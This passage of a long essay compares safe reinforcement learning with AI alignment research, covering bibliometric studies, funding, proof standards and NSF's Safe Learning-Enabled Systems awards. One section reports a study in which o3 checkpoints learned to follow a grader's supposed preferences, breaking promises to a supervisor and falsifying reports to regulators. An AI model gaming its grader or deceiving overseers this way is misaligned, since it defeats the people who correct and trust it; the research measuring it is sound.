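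The study provides almost no information about safe RL. None of its 12 conferences specialises in control or robotics. Its 114 safety keywords include "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "formal verification" but not "safe reinforcement learning", "safe exploration" or "constrained". A safe-RL paper at NeurIPS would enter the data only if it contained one of the listed keywords and the language model then classified its main topic as safety.

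Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, whereas researchers may cite a paper for many reasons, including to criticise it. Co-authorship and citations could give quite different results for safe RL and alignment. Constrained Policy Optimization and Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning share only one author, Abbeel, but that link could make the fields appear close in a co-authorship network even if few other researchers in either field read the other's papers.

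The table compares the four studies on the points that matter for safe RL.

| Study | Material | What links the papers | Control and robotics research | Forum posts | Treatment of safe RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 papers in eight clusters | Citations | Included only in clusters with at least 50% AI papers | No | No cluster of its own |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts at first | Similar titles and abstracts | Included if it counted as alignment | Yes | Some of its authors appear under agent alignment |
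| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 papers | Terms that appear together | Included if the paper was about AI | No | One of four clusters |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers | Shared authors | No specialist conferences | No | No keyword for it |

### Alignment works in one safe-RL review

Survey authors try to cover everything important, so their reference lists are a simple way to check whether researchers in one field know the other's work. The table shows which of nine well-known papers on alignment or AI safety from 2016 to 2022 are cited in the review by Gu and colleagues. A paper counts as cited if it is in the reference list, whatever the reason for the citation.

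| Work | Subject | Cited | Use in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Five kinds of accident | Yes | Presents the safety of RL as an unsolved problem |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | A robot that learns a person's reward | Yes | Supports a definition of safety; example for future research |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Learning a reward from human comparisons | No | – |
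| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | Small test environments | Yes | Benchmark |
| *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Yes | Supports a definition of safety |
| Leike and colleagues (2018) | Alignment through learned rewards | Yes | Supports a definition of safety |
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Trained systems that develop goals of their own | No | – |
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) | Research agenda | Yes | Mentions attacks on AI systems and the safety of robots |
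| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Language models trained with RLHF | No | – |

Gu and colleagues clearly knew the alignment literature, since they cite six of the nine works. But they cite three of the six together to support a single definition, the one based on obedience to human desires. They also recommend that future systems learn safe behaviour from human feedback "like ChatGPT", and link to OpenAI's announcement. They do not cite the 2017 paper that made this method well known in deep RL or the 2022 paper that applied it to language models. They cite five of the six alignment works as arXiv preprints, so a review limited to conference and journal papers would have included only one.

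This check covers one review and nine hand-picked works, and a different selection would change the score. If the list had contained only the 2016 papers and the three that Gu and colleagues leave out, the score would have been two out of five. A single review also cannot show what safe-RL researchers usually cite.

It also covers only one direction. Amodei and colleagues referred readers to García and Fernández's survey in 2016, but later authors may have followed this reference less often. Roytburg and Miller, for example, name safe exploration among the five problems that defined AI safety, but none of their 58 references is a paper on safe RL. However, their subject was the divide between AI safety and ethics, so they had little reason to cite one. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, has a section on Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, which is also one of the 11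 influential works that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from. Safe-RL and alignment researchers thus share at least one reference point.

A fair comparison would need several surveys from each field, all from the same years, and a list of each field's landmark works, chosen in advance. The safe RL list might include Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes, García and Fernández's survey, Constrained Policy Optimization, the shielding paper and the overview of control barrier functions.

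Counting citations automatically would be faster but less reliable. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a 2025 paper on how researchers evaluate AI output, does this for three other fields by searching the titles and abstracts of cited papers for typical words, such as "metric" for one field and "reward" or "policy" for another. It concludes that the three are largely separate. Safe RL and alignment would be hard to tell apart this way, because researchers in both write about safety, rewards and policies.

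## Explanations for the separation

Safe RL and alignment may have grown apart because they study different problems or different machines, because their funders reward different outputs, because their researchers build careers on different kinds of evidence, or because each side doubts the value of the other's work. All five explanations could be true at once. Some of the evidence is data, such as experiments and counts of papers, but much of it is testimony from researchers about their own field or a neighbouring one.

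### Right and wrong specifications

Most safe-RL methods assume that the cost function is already correct. Alignment researchers study systems whose stated objective is wrong or incomplete. If this difference separates the communities, alignment researchers should be working on failures that a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) cannot describe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied one such failure in language models.

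A reward-seeking model acts on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores its outputs, even when its users or developers want something else. The researchers' shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Usually, though, the grader rewards what the developers intended, and then a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave identically. To distinguish them, the researchers changed what the model had learned about the grader:

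1. They used a language model to write thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers. In these documents the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each followed the grader's supposed preference.

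The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users prefer. If they mentioned only the grader's preference, the model might infer that users shared it and follow it to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They first tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, which required training 144 separate models. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the later checkpoints followed the grader more often than the early ones did. Choices between the other authorities changed much less.

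They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

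A cost limit would not have solved this problem. Suppose the developers give every broken promise a cost of 1. If the grader checks promises during training, an honest policy and a reward-seeking one both keep them, so both have an expected cost of zero. A constrained learning algorithm then has no basis for choosing the honest one. A safety filter that disabled the editing tool would have prevented this particular violation, but only if someone had foreseen it.

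Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested. On two of their four main coding evaluations, the trend was weaker and the evidence mixed. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method gave the expected result for two, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

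Paper counts also fit this explanation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the research in their review into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and unusual data, and the smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on whether an agent would let people correct it. Their sample contained no forum posts, which probably explains part of this imbalance.

The experiment shows that alignment includes a problem outside the usual CMDP, but it does not show that this difference caused the researchers to separate. Abbeel, after all, worked on both kinds of problem at Berkeley.

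### Known physics

Control engineers need to assume that a machine behaves consistently. In *Small World Models* (2026), notes for a graduate course, Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley researcher in machine learning and control, calls this assumption the backbone of control engineering. The mathematical model of the machine, however, can be quite inaccurate, because feedback corrects many errors.

For example, let x be a robot's distance from the middle of the pavement. Without steering, each step multiplies x by an unknown factor a between 0 and 2. If the controller subtracts the current value of x at each step, the next value is (a − 1)x. Since a − 1 lies between −1 and 1, x shrinks towards zero whatever a is. But if each measurement arrives one step late, the same rule makes x swing back and forth forever. The engineer does not need the exact value of a, but must know how to measure x, how steering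 affects it and how long the delays are.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of x. Its developers can read all of its billions of parameters, but they can't calculate from them whether its next thousand answers will be honest. Optimal control, which looks for the best way to steer a system, requires even more knowledge than simple feedback. In another set of lecture notes, Recht writes that it "wants to work on very specified systems" and asks what happens when the model of the system is wrong or nobody can measure the state.

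A commenter in an online alignment discussion similarly suggested that people on the forum usually picture advanced AI as an opaque machine that maximises some reward, whereas robotics researchers picture a program whose structure they control because they write it. This is one person's impression, but it fits how developers make language models, since they write the training program but not the resulting behaviour.

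Robots that use cameras are a harder case for this explanation, because known physics covers only their bodies. Recht (2020) pointed out in *What We've Learned to Control* that control methods usually assume errors in the estimated state follow a bell curve or stay within a fixed bound, but errors from learned vision do neither. With standard machine-learning analysis, engineers could guarantee a bound only by densely sampling all possible situations, which is impractical. Control engineers took up the problem anyway, for example by building the monitors in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. They will evidently work on a machine with a part that nobody can model, at least if they understand the rest.

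Some researchers are trying to find out what a capable agent must contain, whatever its design. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from classical results in control and RL, which show that an agent *can* behave optimally by using a model of its environment, but not that it *must* have one. Under a 1970 theorem, successful control does require a model, but the theorem defines a model so loosely that an agent that always takes the same action can satisfy the definition on a simple task.

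Nayebi builds on a stronger theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025. They proved that any agent that performs well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of how its actions change the environment. The theorem assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and never chooses at random. Language-model agents usually meet neither condition, so the result does not yet give control engineers a model they could use. But Nayebi's stated aim is to understand both how agents produce useful behaviour and how people can keep control of them, which combines the interests of the two communities.

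### What funders pay for

DARPA asked for assurance cases and tests on vehicles, and NSF, in its first cyber-physical systems call, favoured general methods with a mathematical definition of correct behaviour. A researcher with either kind of grant had good reason to produce a proof or a working machine. The donors who supported early alignment research were more interested in the long-term effects of AI.

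The o3 experiment suggests that access may matter as much as money. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work with OpenAI, and it required unreleased checkpoints from the company's training run. A public grant cannot buy those checkpoints, so even a well-funded control engineer at a university could have been unable to repeat the experiment.

Other cases suggest that funders' demands did not strictly determine what researchers worked on. Google researchers wrote safe RL papers that acknowledged no outside grant, and some Berkeley papers on safe RL had the same funders as Berkeley papers on alignment.

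Funders may have had more influence through the meetings they paid for. In 2020, Recht praised recent gatherings on learning and control, including an NSF-funded workshop. Researchers who meet regularly learn each other's vocabulary, and Recht thought that a shared language was one of the main benefits of the theoretical work of those years. He was describing learning and control, so extending his account to alignment, whose researchers had no comparable public program at the time, is an inference.

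### Careers and standards of proof

Even control and RL, which overlap a great deal, reward different work. Recht's tutorial *reinforcement learning through the optimization lens* lists their "disciplinary biases". In this list, control belongs to engineering departments, deals with continuous quantities, starts from models and appears in the IEEE Transactions journals, while RL belongs to computer science, deals with discrete quantities, starts from data and appears in *Science*. The list is a deliberate simplification, but a young researcher who wants a job in one of these departments has to satisfy that field's reviewers.

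The two fields also measure success differently. *The driver and the engineer* (2020) contrasts RL, which emphasizes the best expected performance, with robust control, which emphasizes worst cases and errors in the model. It compares them to the driver and the engineer of a racing car, who do very different jobs and need each other. Recht compares an image classifier that was right 88.5% of the time, an excellent result for machine learning in 2020, with the failure rates of around one in a billion that reliable autonomy would need. The classifier's error rate is more than a hundred million times as high as that.

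High standards of proof can also draw researchers towards problems that lend themselves to proof. Recht's own group spent a long time on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in which a machine obeys linear equations and the controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. The group studied the case where the equations are unknown. With enough data, the best approach is to estimate them and then act as if the estimates were correct. Proving this took new mathematics, but engineers had been using the approach since the mid-1960s. By Recht's account, the result did not bring anyone closer to solving new problems in robotics.

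Different standards are not enough to keep two fields apart. Control and machine learning also have different standards, but by 2020 their joint conference, Learning for Dynamics and Control, had met twice.

Some alignment researchers are also interested in mathematical guarantees. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically without waiting for it to fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of the plan. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the model and use it to improve a mathematical estimator of the model's behaviour. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would estimate the probability of catastrophe, which further training would then reduce.

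Testing alone can hardly establish that a failure is extremely rare, and the same is true of aircraft accidents. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure. Winer makes clear that ARC's pipeline is still a hope, but it is meant to produce the kind of evidence that an aviation regulator would recognise.

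### Doubts on both sides

Recht's *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), also written for the graduate course, argues that AI and control differ above all in temperament. It describes AI researchers as building things, chasing benchmark scores and fixing faults as they appear, while control theorists want people to learn difficult mathematics before they build anything, because an aircraft that fails can kill its passengers. Recht scornfully describes AI safety researchers as expecting to make AI safe by spending billions on a superintelligent system. This description fits some company researchers better than the whole field, and the essay offers no data on what AI safety researchers believe.

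In the position paper *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) makes a more detailed complaint from the perspective of control theory. Perrier argues that alignment research lacks formal theory, so many results are observations about particular models and are hard to compare or generalise. Perrier also argues that the field lacks coordination between methods that act on different parts of an AI system. For instance, a badly designed training set could undermine a good filter on the model's outputs. Perrier proposes a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack", which runs from computer hardware through training and behaviour to society, and wants researchers to state which layer each method controls and how it affects the others.

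Alignment researchers can answer that guarantees about simple models do not transfer to real AI systems. Perrier's own example illustrates the difficulty. It treats the model's parameters as a state w, which each training step moves towards a target w\*. It also assumes that a measure of behaviour y, such as toxicity, is a known weighted sum of the parameters plus random noise. These assumptions make training an LQR problem with an exact solution. In the one-parameter case, with equal weight on error and effort, the best controller removes about 62% of the remaining distance to the target at each step.

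The solution is correct, but a developer who knew the target parameters could load them directly into the model. Nobody knows them, and a language model's behaviour is not a weighted sum of its parameters. Perrier calls the example a toy and answers the general objection by pointing to branches of control theory designed for uncertain and very large systems. Perrier argues that approximate models could still provide useful bounds, and that game theory could account for systems that exploit a badly written objective. The paper does not demonstrate this on a real language model, and it lists "tractable but faithful formal models of AI agent dynamics" among the tasks for future research. Language models differ from robots mainly in lacking such models.

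An online exchange between two researchers shows the same disagreement. The first had proved that a certain kind of learning agent, with one of its parameters set high enough, would not aim to kill everyone and would still reach at least human-level performance. This researcher complained that the alignment community had largely ignored the theorem, and pointed out that a forum post about it had received 22 upvotes and one comment. The second, who had put some of the first researcher's work on a syllabus, replied that the theorem depends on being able to build such an agent and give it suitable initial beliefs. The second researcher also argued that academics often make assumptions that keep the mathematics manageable but leave the result barely relevant.

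The critic also admitted that very few people in the community had the background to judge the paper. The first researcher answered that a theorem's assumptions are at least explicit, and that nobody had tried to learn whether the obstacles could be overcome. Both had a stake in the argument, and neither offered data on how alignment researchers choose what to read. But a lack of training would explain some of the community's silence about the paper even if the theorem were highly relevant.

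Control theorists have the same difficulty with their own literature. In 2020, Recht called robust control "encrypted" because its textbooks contain a lot of mathematics but often don't explain why anyone studies a particular problem. In 2026, he was not sure that Berkeley ever teaches the subject.

Recht also agrees with part of the alignment side's answer. Early work showed that LQR controllers tolerate substantial errors in the model of the machine. *At least it's an ethos?* recalls John Doyle's counterexample, in which this tolerance disappears once the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. The essay concludes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor" and that real robustness comes from engineering experience, including years of simulation and pilot programs. A robotics experiment supports this worry. When Paudel and Borquez gave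 a simulated drone noisy position estimates, a standard safety filter failed to prevent most collisions.

However, test results can also fail to transfer. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise about 91% of the time when its training documents said the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only that result would have badly misjudged how it behaved in the other condition. A proof at least lists the assumptions that need checking.

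Long (2026), a doctoral student trained in safety engineering among safety-assurance researchers at the University of York, raises a related doubt in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, written for alignment readers. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually concentrate on harm from its intended use. A delivery robot's boundary runs around its body and software, but it is much less clear where the boundary lies for an agent that can write programs and run them on other people's computers. Long argues that attempts to draw this boundary quickly run into the unsolved scientific questions that agent foundations researchers study.

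Some of the distrust is social. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere around AI safety's association with existential risk, and note that some researchers question what the AI safety community contributes. This is their reading of the debate, and their review does not measure this distrust.

### Where the barrier fell

These explanations can be compared by looking at people who moved between fields while some of the supposed barriers were still in place.

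| Case | Machines | Differences they had to overcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley, 2016–2017 | Robots, mostly simulated | Stated limits in one paper, unknown goals in another | Constrained Policy Optimization and Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning |
| Achiam's move from Berkeley to OpenAI | Simulated robots | University research and company research | Safety Gym |
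| Control and machine-learning researchers by 2020 | Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | Departments, journals and standards of proof | A joint conference and a shared vocabulary |
| Nayebi, 2026 | AI agents in general | Classical theory and agents of unknown design | A research program on what capable agents must contain |
| Long, 2026 | Highly capable AI systems | Safety engineering and open questions about agents | An argument that established methods are hard to apply |

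In the first three cases, researchers overcame differences in problem, employer or standards of proof and produced algorithms, a benchmark and a conference. All three involved robots or other physical systems. The two cases from 2026 concern general AI agents and have so far produced a research program and a warning. This pattern suggests that the difference between machines is the most important barrier, especially since alignment research turned to language models.

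The comparison covers only five cases, all of people who crossed, and the newest have had little time to produce results. It also can't fully separate the effect of changing the machine from the effect of changing the problem. Moving from a robot to a chatbot removes the known physics and also makes the right behaviour much harder to specify, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's example of the child and the metal bowl.

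Distrust looks more like a consequence of the separation than its original cause. By 2020, Recht had spent about five years working between machine learning and control, despite serious doubts about both. The critic of the theorem wanted more formal work in AI safety. People with such views might well collaborate if they had a common system to work on. Language-model agents that edit files or operate websites could be such a system, because a computer can record much of the state they act on and check some of their actions before they take effect.

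## The NSF program co-funded by Open Philanthropy

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it ran in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals combined the aims of an agency that had funded control engineers for decades with those of donors concerned about advanced AI. It was the most direct attempt yet by a grant program to bring the two research traditions together. Most award recipients, however, came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods.

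### What applicants had to show

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Applicants could choose between two project sizes.

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Duration | Up to three years | Up to four years |
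| Awards at each deadline | Up to five | Up to four |

If NSF made every possible award at the maximum size, each round would cost exactly $10 million.

Every proposal needed four labelled sections, and NSF returned any proposal without them unread by reviewers. A team working on the delivery robot might have filled them in as follows:

1. **Components.** The robot has a neural network that recognises pedestrians and a learned policy that steers. The team explains why learning suits these tasks.
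2. **Rationale.** The robot must not touch a pedestrian. The team defines this precisely in plain language and explains why it matters.
3. **Safety plan.** The property holds on dry pavements in daylight. The team describes an automated or partly automated way to check how far the robot has it.
4. **Validation.** The team tests the robot in simulation and builds prototypes. For a Synergy project, it also has to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

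The plan resembles DARPA's assurance case, in which evidence supports a claim under stated conditions. NSF was more flexible about the evidence, accepting experimental as well as mathematical definitions of safety. It also conceded that proving a learned component safe for every input might be impossible. It would consider the program a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe in unpredictable surroundings and then support the explanation with rigorous evidence.

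NSF also excluded projects that applied existing machine learning without studying its safety, and projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. For example, a more accurate pedestrian detector would make the delivery robot safer, but that alone would not qualify. This rule directed the money towards work that companies had less commercial reason to do, much as IAPS later looked for safety topics that companies would neglect.

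The program also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, including work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Attacks and defences soon became a large part of AI safety research, so the exclusion removed one of the subjects on which academics and alignment researchers might most easily have collaborated.

### Phrases from two traditions

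NSF did not identify who drafted which passage, but some of the wording is much more typical of one tradition than the other.

| Phrase in the call | Closer tradition | What it could mean for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Alignment | The robot skilfully throws every parcel over a fence and earns the full reward |
| "interpreting the internal logic of learned models" | Alignment | Researchers inspect the network and find that it recognises people by the road markings around them |
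| "end-to-end safety guarantees" | Engineering | A guarantee covers the camera, the software and the brakes together |
| "environmental assumptions" | Engineering | The guarantee applies only on dry pavements in daylight |
| "unknown unknowns" | Both | An animal that the designers never considered runs in front of the robot |

The first phrase describes a failure that ordinary tests of skill would miss, because the robot is good at what it does. NSF called such failures "silent", and also applied the term to systems that report too much confidence in unfamiliar conditions. The second phrase appears in a passage on finding behaviour that external testing could not reveal, which is a common reason for interpretability research in alignment. The division isn't strict, since formal-methods researchers also analyse the inside of a neural network when they verify it.

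Alignment researchers at universities could have applied, since the call covered general-purpose learned systems that developers adapt to many uses, including language models. The harder requirement was to define safety precisely. An applicant who wanted to study unintended objectives had to say how to recognise one. This is sometimes possible. The later experiment on OpenAI's o3, for instance, measured how much more often a model broke its promises when it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task. A proposal could have set a limit on that difference, but the limit would have covered only one kind of promise in one kind of task. Nobody has a similar measure for every goal that people might not want a model to have.

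### Who paid and who decided

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to distribute among the program's research projects, and classed it under potential risks from advanced AI. If this was the philanthropies' entire contribution, they paid a quarter of the planned $20 million and taxpayers paid the rest. That share is a best estimate, because the call gives only the total. The grant was much smaller than the $30 million Open Philanthropy had awarded OpenAI in 2017.

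Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could influence the call for proposals, but NSF managed the peer review, and its reviewers and program officers determined which proposals received money. The philanthropies could observe the process, read panel summaries and reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and receive the projects' annual and final reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

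NSF also planned annual meetings of the lead researchers and encouraged their students to attend. It wanted to create a community that both designed safe systems and reasoned rigorously about them, as it had tried to do for cyber-physical systems 15 years earlier.

### The first eleven awards

NSF announced 11 first-round projects totaling $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. That was two more than it had expected to fund. The table groups the projects by main subject, using NSF's short summaries.

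| Main subject | Projects | Lead or partner universities |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors, safety filters and adaptation during use | 3 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Stress testing and verification | 2 | Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
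| Power grids in changing conditions | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Wisconsin |

Some projects fit more than one row, such as the Pennsylvania project on safe reinforcement learning, which also uses formal methods and robotics. Assigning these projects to different rows would not change the overall pattern. Eight of the 11 projects continue familiar work on safe learning, control or verification, and only two are mainly about generative AI.

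Those two projects come closest to alignment. Harvard's project, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, seeks mathematical assurance that systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The project at UCLA and Illinois develops ways to verify and enforce constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, and NSF lists alignment with human values among the project's expected benefits. But the methods proposed in both projects rely on guarantees, checks and constraints, so they are closer to control and formal methods than to RLHF.

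None of the 11 summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, although NSF had invited this. Each summary is only a sentence or two long, so a project could still include such work. As with NSF's other programs, it is unclear without data on declined proposals whether reviewers rejected alignment proposals or received few of them.

The investigators' fields fit the program's topics. According to Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Science of Safe AI*, most of the investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The project at Illinois and South Carolina is typical in that it mixes departments but stays close to engineering. Taylor Tucker, in an article for the University of Illinois, lists its leaders as a professor of mechanical science, a computer scientist, and an electrical engineer who was once a postdoctoral researcher in the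 mechanical science professor's laboratory.

One second-round project follows the same pattern. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a collaboration that draws on control theory, formal methods and the study of several autonomous systems acting together. The project began in October 2024 and is due to run until September 2027. Aerospace engineer Kyriakos Vamvoudakis leads Georgia Tech's part with $400,000 from NSF, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. Andreas Malikopoulos leads Cornell's part.

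Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025), in slides with the same title as the project, plan a monitor that looks for abnormal behaviour offline and a separate method that learns safely during operation within a predetermined time. They intend to test both with small robotic cars in a model city and with people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. NSF had expected to make about nine awards in this round, and a single project cannot show whether the others moved closer to alignment.

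### Early work from the projects

By February 2025, the projects had mostly produced designs and component methods. Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang (2025), in *DeSimplex*, presented the Illinois and South Carolina project, which updates the Simplex architecture for vehicles with learned perception. It runs two complete systems side by side:

1. The high-performance system sees, plans and steers with learned components, using data from all sensors. Nobody has verified it.
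2. The high-assurance system does the same tasks with verified components, using only the reliable sensors. It plans for the worst case.
3. A monitor continually estimates how uncertain and how reliable the learned components are.
4. Before the vehicle starts, the engineers calculate a "safety tube", a region around its path within which the high-assurance system can keep it safe.
5. When the vehicle or an obstacle approaches the edge of the tube, a switch hands control to the high-assurance system.

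The learned system keeps collecting data and learning while the backup is in control, so it can recover and take over again. In simpler arrangements, the backup may control the machine safely but leave the original problem unsolved. As in other Simplex designs, the size of the safe region depends on what the backup can do.

Hovakimyan and colleagues list seven papers published or accepted for publication, but report no measurements of the combined system's safety. The papers cover parts of the problem, such as controlling a drone in difficult winds and correcting overconfidence in three-dimensional maps. The paper on guaranteed safety with tubes, which is central to the project, was still in preparation. Other papers have a less obvious connection to safety, including one that turns a single video into an interactive environment, although such environments might help with testing.

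The second project tries to make learned components easier to verify. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) reports work on replacing a large neural network with several small ones and transitions between them, and on compressing a network in a trustworthy way. Both approaches could help because the time and memory needed for verification can rise steeply with a network's size. But a proof about a compressed network applies to the original only if the researchers can also bound how far the two networks' outputs differ. For example, if the compressed network always estimates that a pedestrian is at least two metres from the robot, and its estimates are always within half a metre of the original's, then the original's estimates are always at least one and a half metres.

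Xiang's group at Augusta and Hoang-Dung Tran's at Nebraska are working together, and they also plan to develop a new specification language. Users could ask qualitative questions, such as whether the robot can hit anyone, and quantitative ones, such as how likely it is to do so. A yes-or-no answer is clearer, but for a complicated robot the answer will often be "yes", which isn't helpful.

A third project, by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how much freedom the call left in defining safety. They apply "end-to-end" to the whole cycle of designing and using a robot, rather than to all of its parts (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). Before use, they expose the robot to varied and deliberately difficult conditions. During use, the robot should recognise when it meets something outside its training and balance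 safety against learning more. They then use the new data to improve the next design.

Matni and Pappas also want a theory of which data help most with safety. A four-legged robot learns much more about slipping from one step on a patch of oil than from hours on flat ground. To collect such data, some robots have to slip, and Matni was "okay with losing a few robots" if later ones succeeded. That is reasonable for a search-and-rescue robot on a test course, but a robot among pedestrians or an agent with access to somebody's files could not learn this way.

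### The 2025 workshop

On 26 February 2025, the program's investigators met other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including people invited from machine-learning theory and natural language processing. Alur and colleagues explain that the investigators needed perspectives beyond their own because researchers in robotics and control have fairly clear ideas of what safe operation means, whereas safety for a chatbot or a system that recommends medical treatment is less well defined and depends more on context.

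Participants sorted definitions of safety into three groups. Safety with respect to a system's state covers rules such as keeping a car below the speed limit or a drone away from the ceiling. Safety with respect to adversaries means withstanding attacks. Safety with respect to people includes whether a system can explain its behaviour and limits to them. Some participants considered a model unsafe if it gave a correct answer for the wrong reasons. That view is much closer to alignment than to the usual definition of a safe set, where only the outcome matters.

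One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which the 2023 call had excluded. It focused on language models, vision-language models and AI agents. The group asked how to define and guarantee the safety of the commands an agent sends to other software, and whether such a guarantee was feasible. It also recommended more work on interpretability, which it thought could help both attackers and defenders, and noted that studies were sometimes limited to toy examples.

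The workshop broadened the program mainly within academia. The roughly 80 people named in the report came almost entirely from universities and NSF, with a few from IBM, the software company Galois and NASA. The report lists nobody under OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or an alignment non-profit. Affiliations may not reflect personal interests, however. The participants included Jaime Fisac and Andrea Bajcsy, who had written about the difference between human values and human needs. Claire Tomlin, who had worked on reachability since the 1990s, also attended.

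Alur and colleagues call for cooperation between researchers in human-AI interaction, machine-learning theory, foundation models and formal methods. Alignment is not listed as a separate community, though some of its subjects could fit under human-AI interaction and foundation models. The report has no section on models that pursue goals of their own or behave well only because they recognise a test. It does have some connection to alignment research through two of its 16 references, one co-written by Stuart Russell and the other by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Hadfield-Menell's paper, cited in the part on attacks and defences, is about making language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviour.

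The report also argues that safety is a good subject for academics with government grants, because companies have difficulty making money from it and therefore give it lower priority. This argument is most plausible for guarantees that customers cannot easily observe.

### The National Academies' two cultures

Open Philanthropy also paid for the National Academies' 2025 study on machine learning in safety-critical systems. Pappas chaired the committee of ten, whose members came from universities, IBM and Microsoft. He also held one of the first 11 NSF awards, and the University of Pennsylvania hosted the workshop. The program, the workshop report and the study are therefore not fully independent evidence of what the field needs, though outside experts reviewed the study before publication.

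The study's main finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. The National Academies say that the two communities interact minimally and that machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter dangerous applications without examining all the risks. Safety engineers are sceptical of AI, and some of their standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

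*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) summarises a webinar at which committee members described how machine learning differs from safety engineering. Thomas Dietterich said that machine learning usually focuses on average accuracy, while safety engineering focuses on the worst case. Pappas said that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate to make it safe, while machine-learning researchers want models that work everywhere.

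Alignment researchers do not fully belong to either of the study's two cultures. Like the safety engineers, they often care about the worst case, as Navaie argued they should. But they study general-purpose models, which developers do not restrict to a small set of conditions. Reconciling the two cultures would therefore give alignment researchers better tools for rare failures, but it would not settle how to apply those tools to a system without a defined operating domain.

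The National Academies make a comparison similar to Recht's. The best image classifier they cite was wrong 3% of the time on a standard test, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because one misclassified photograph rarely causes an accident and a vehicle's camera takes many photographs of the same pedestrian. Still, the study is surely right that better training alone will not close the gap.

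Engineers can instead combine unreliable components. If a pedestrian detector misses 3% of people, six detectors that fail independently would all miss the same person with probability

0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

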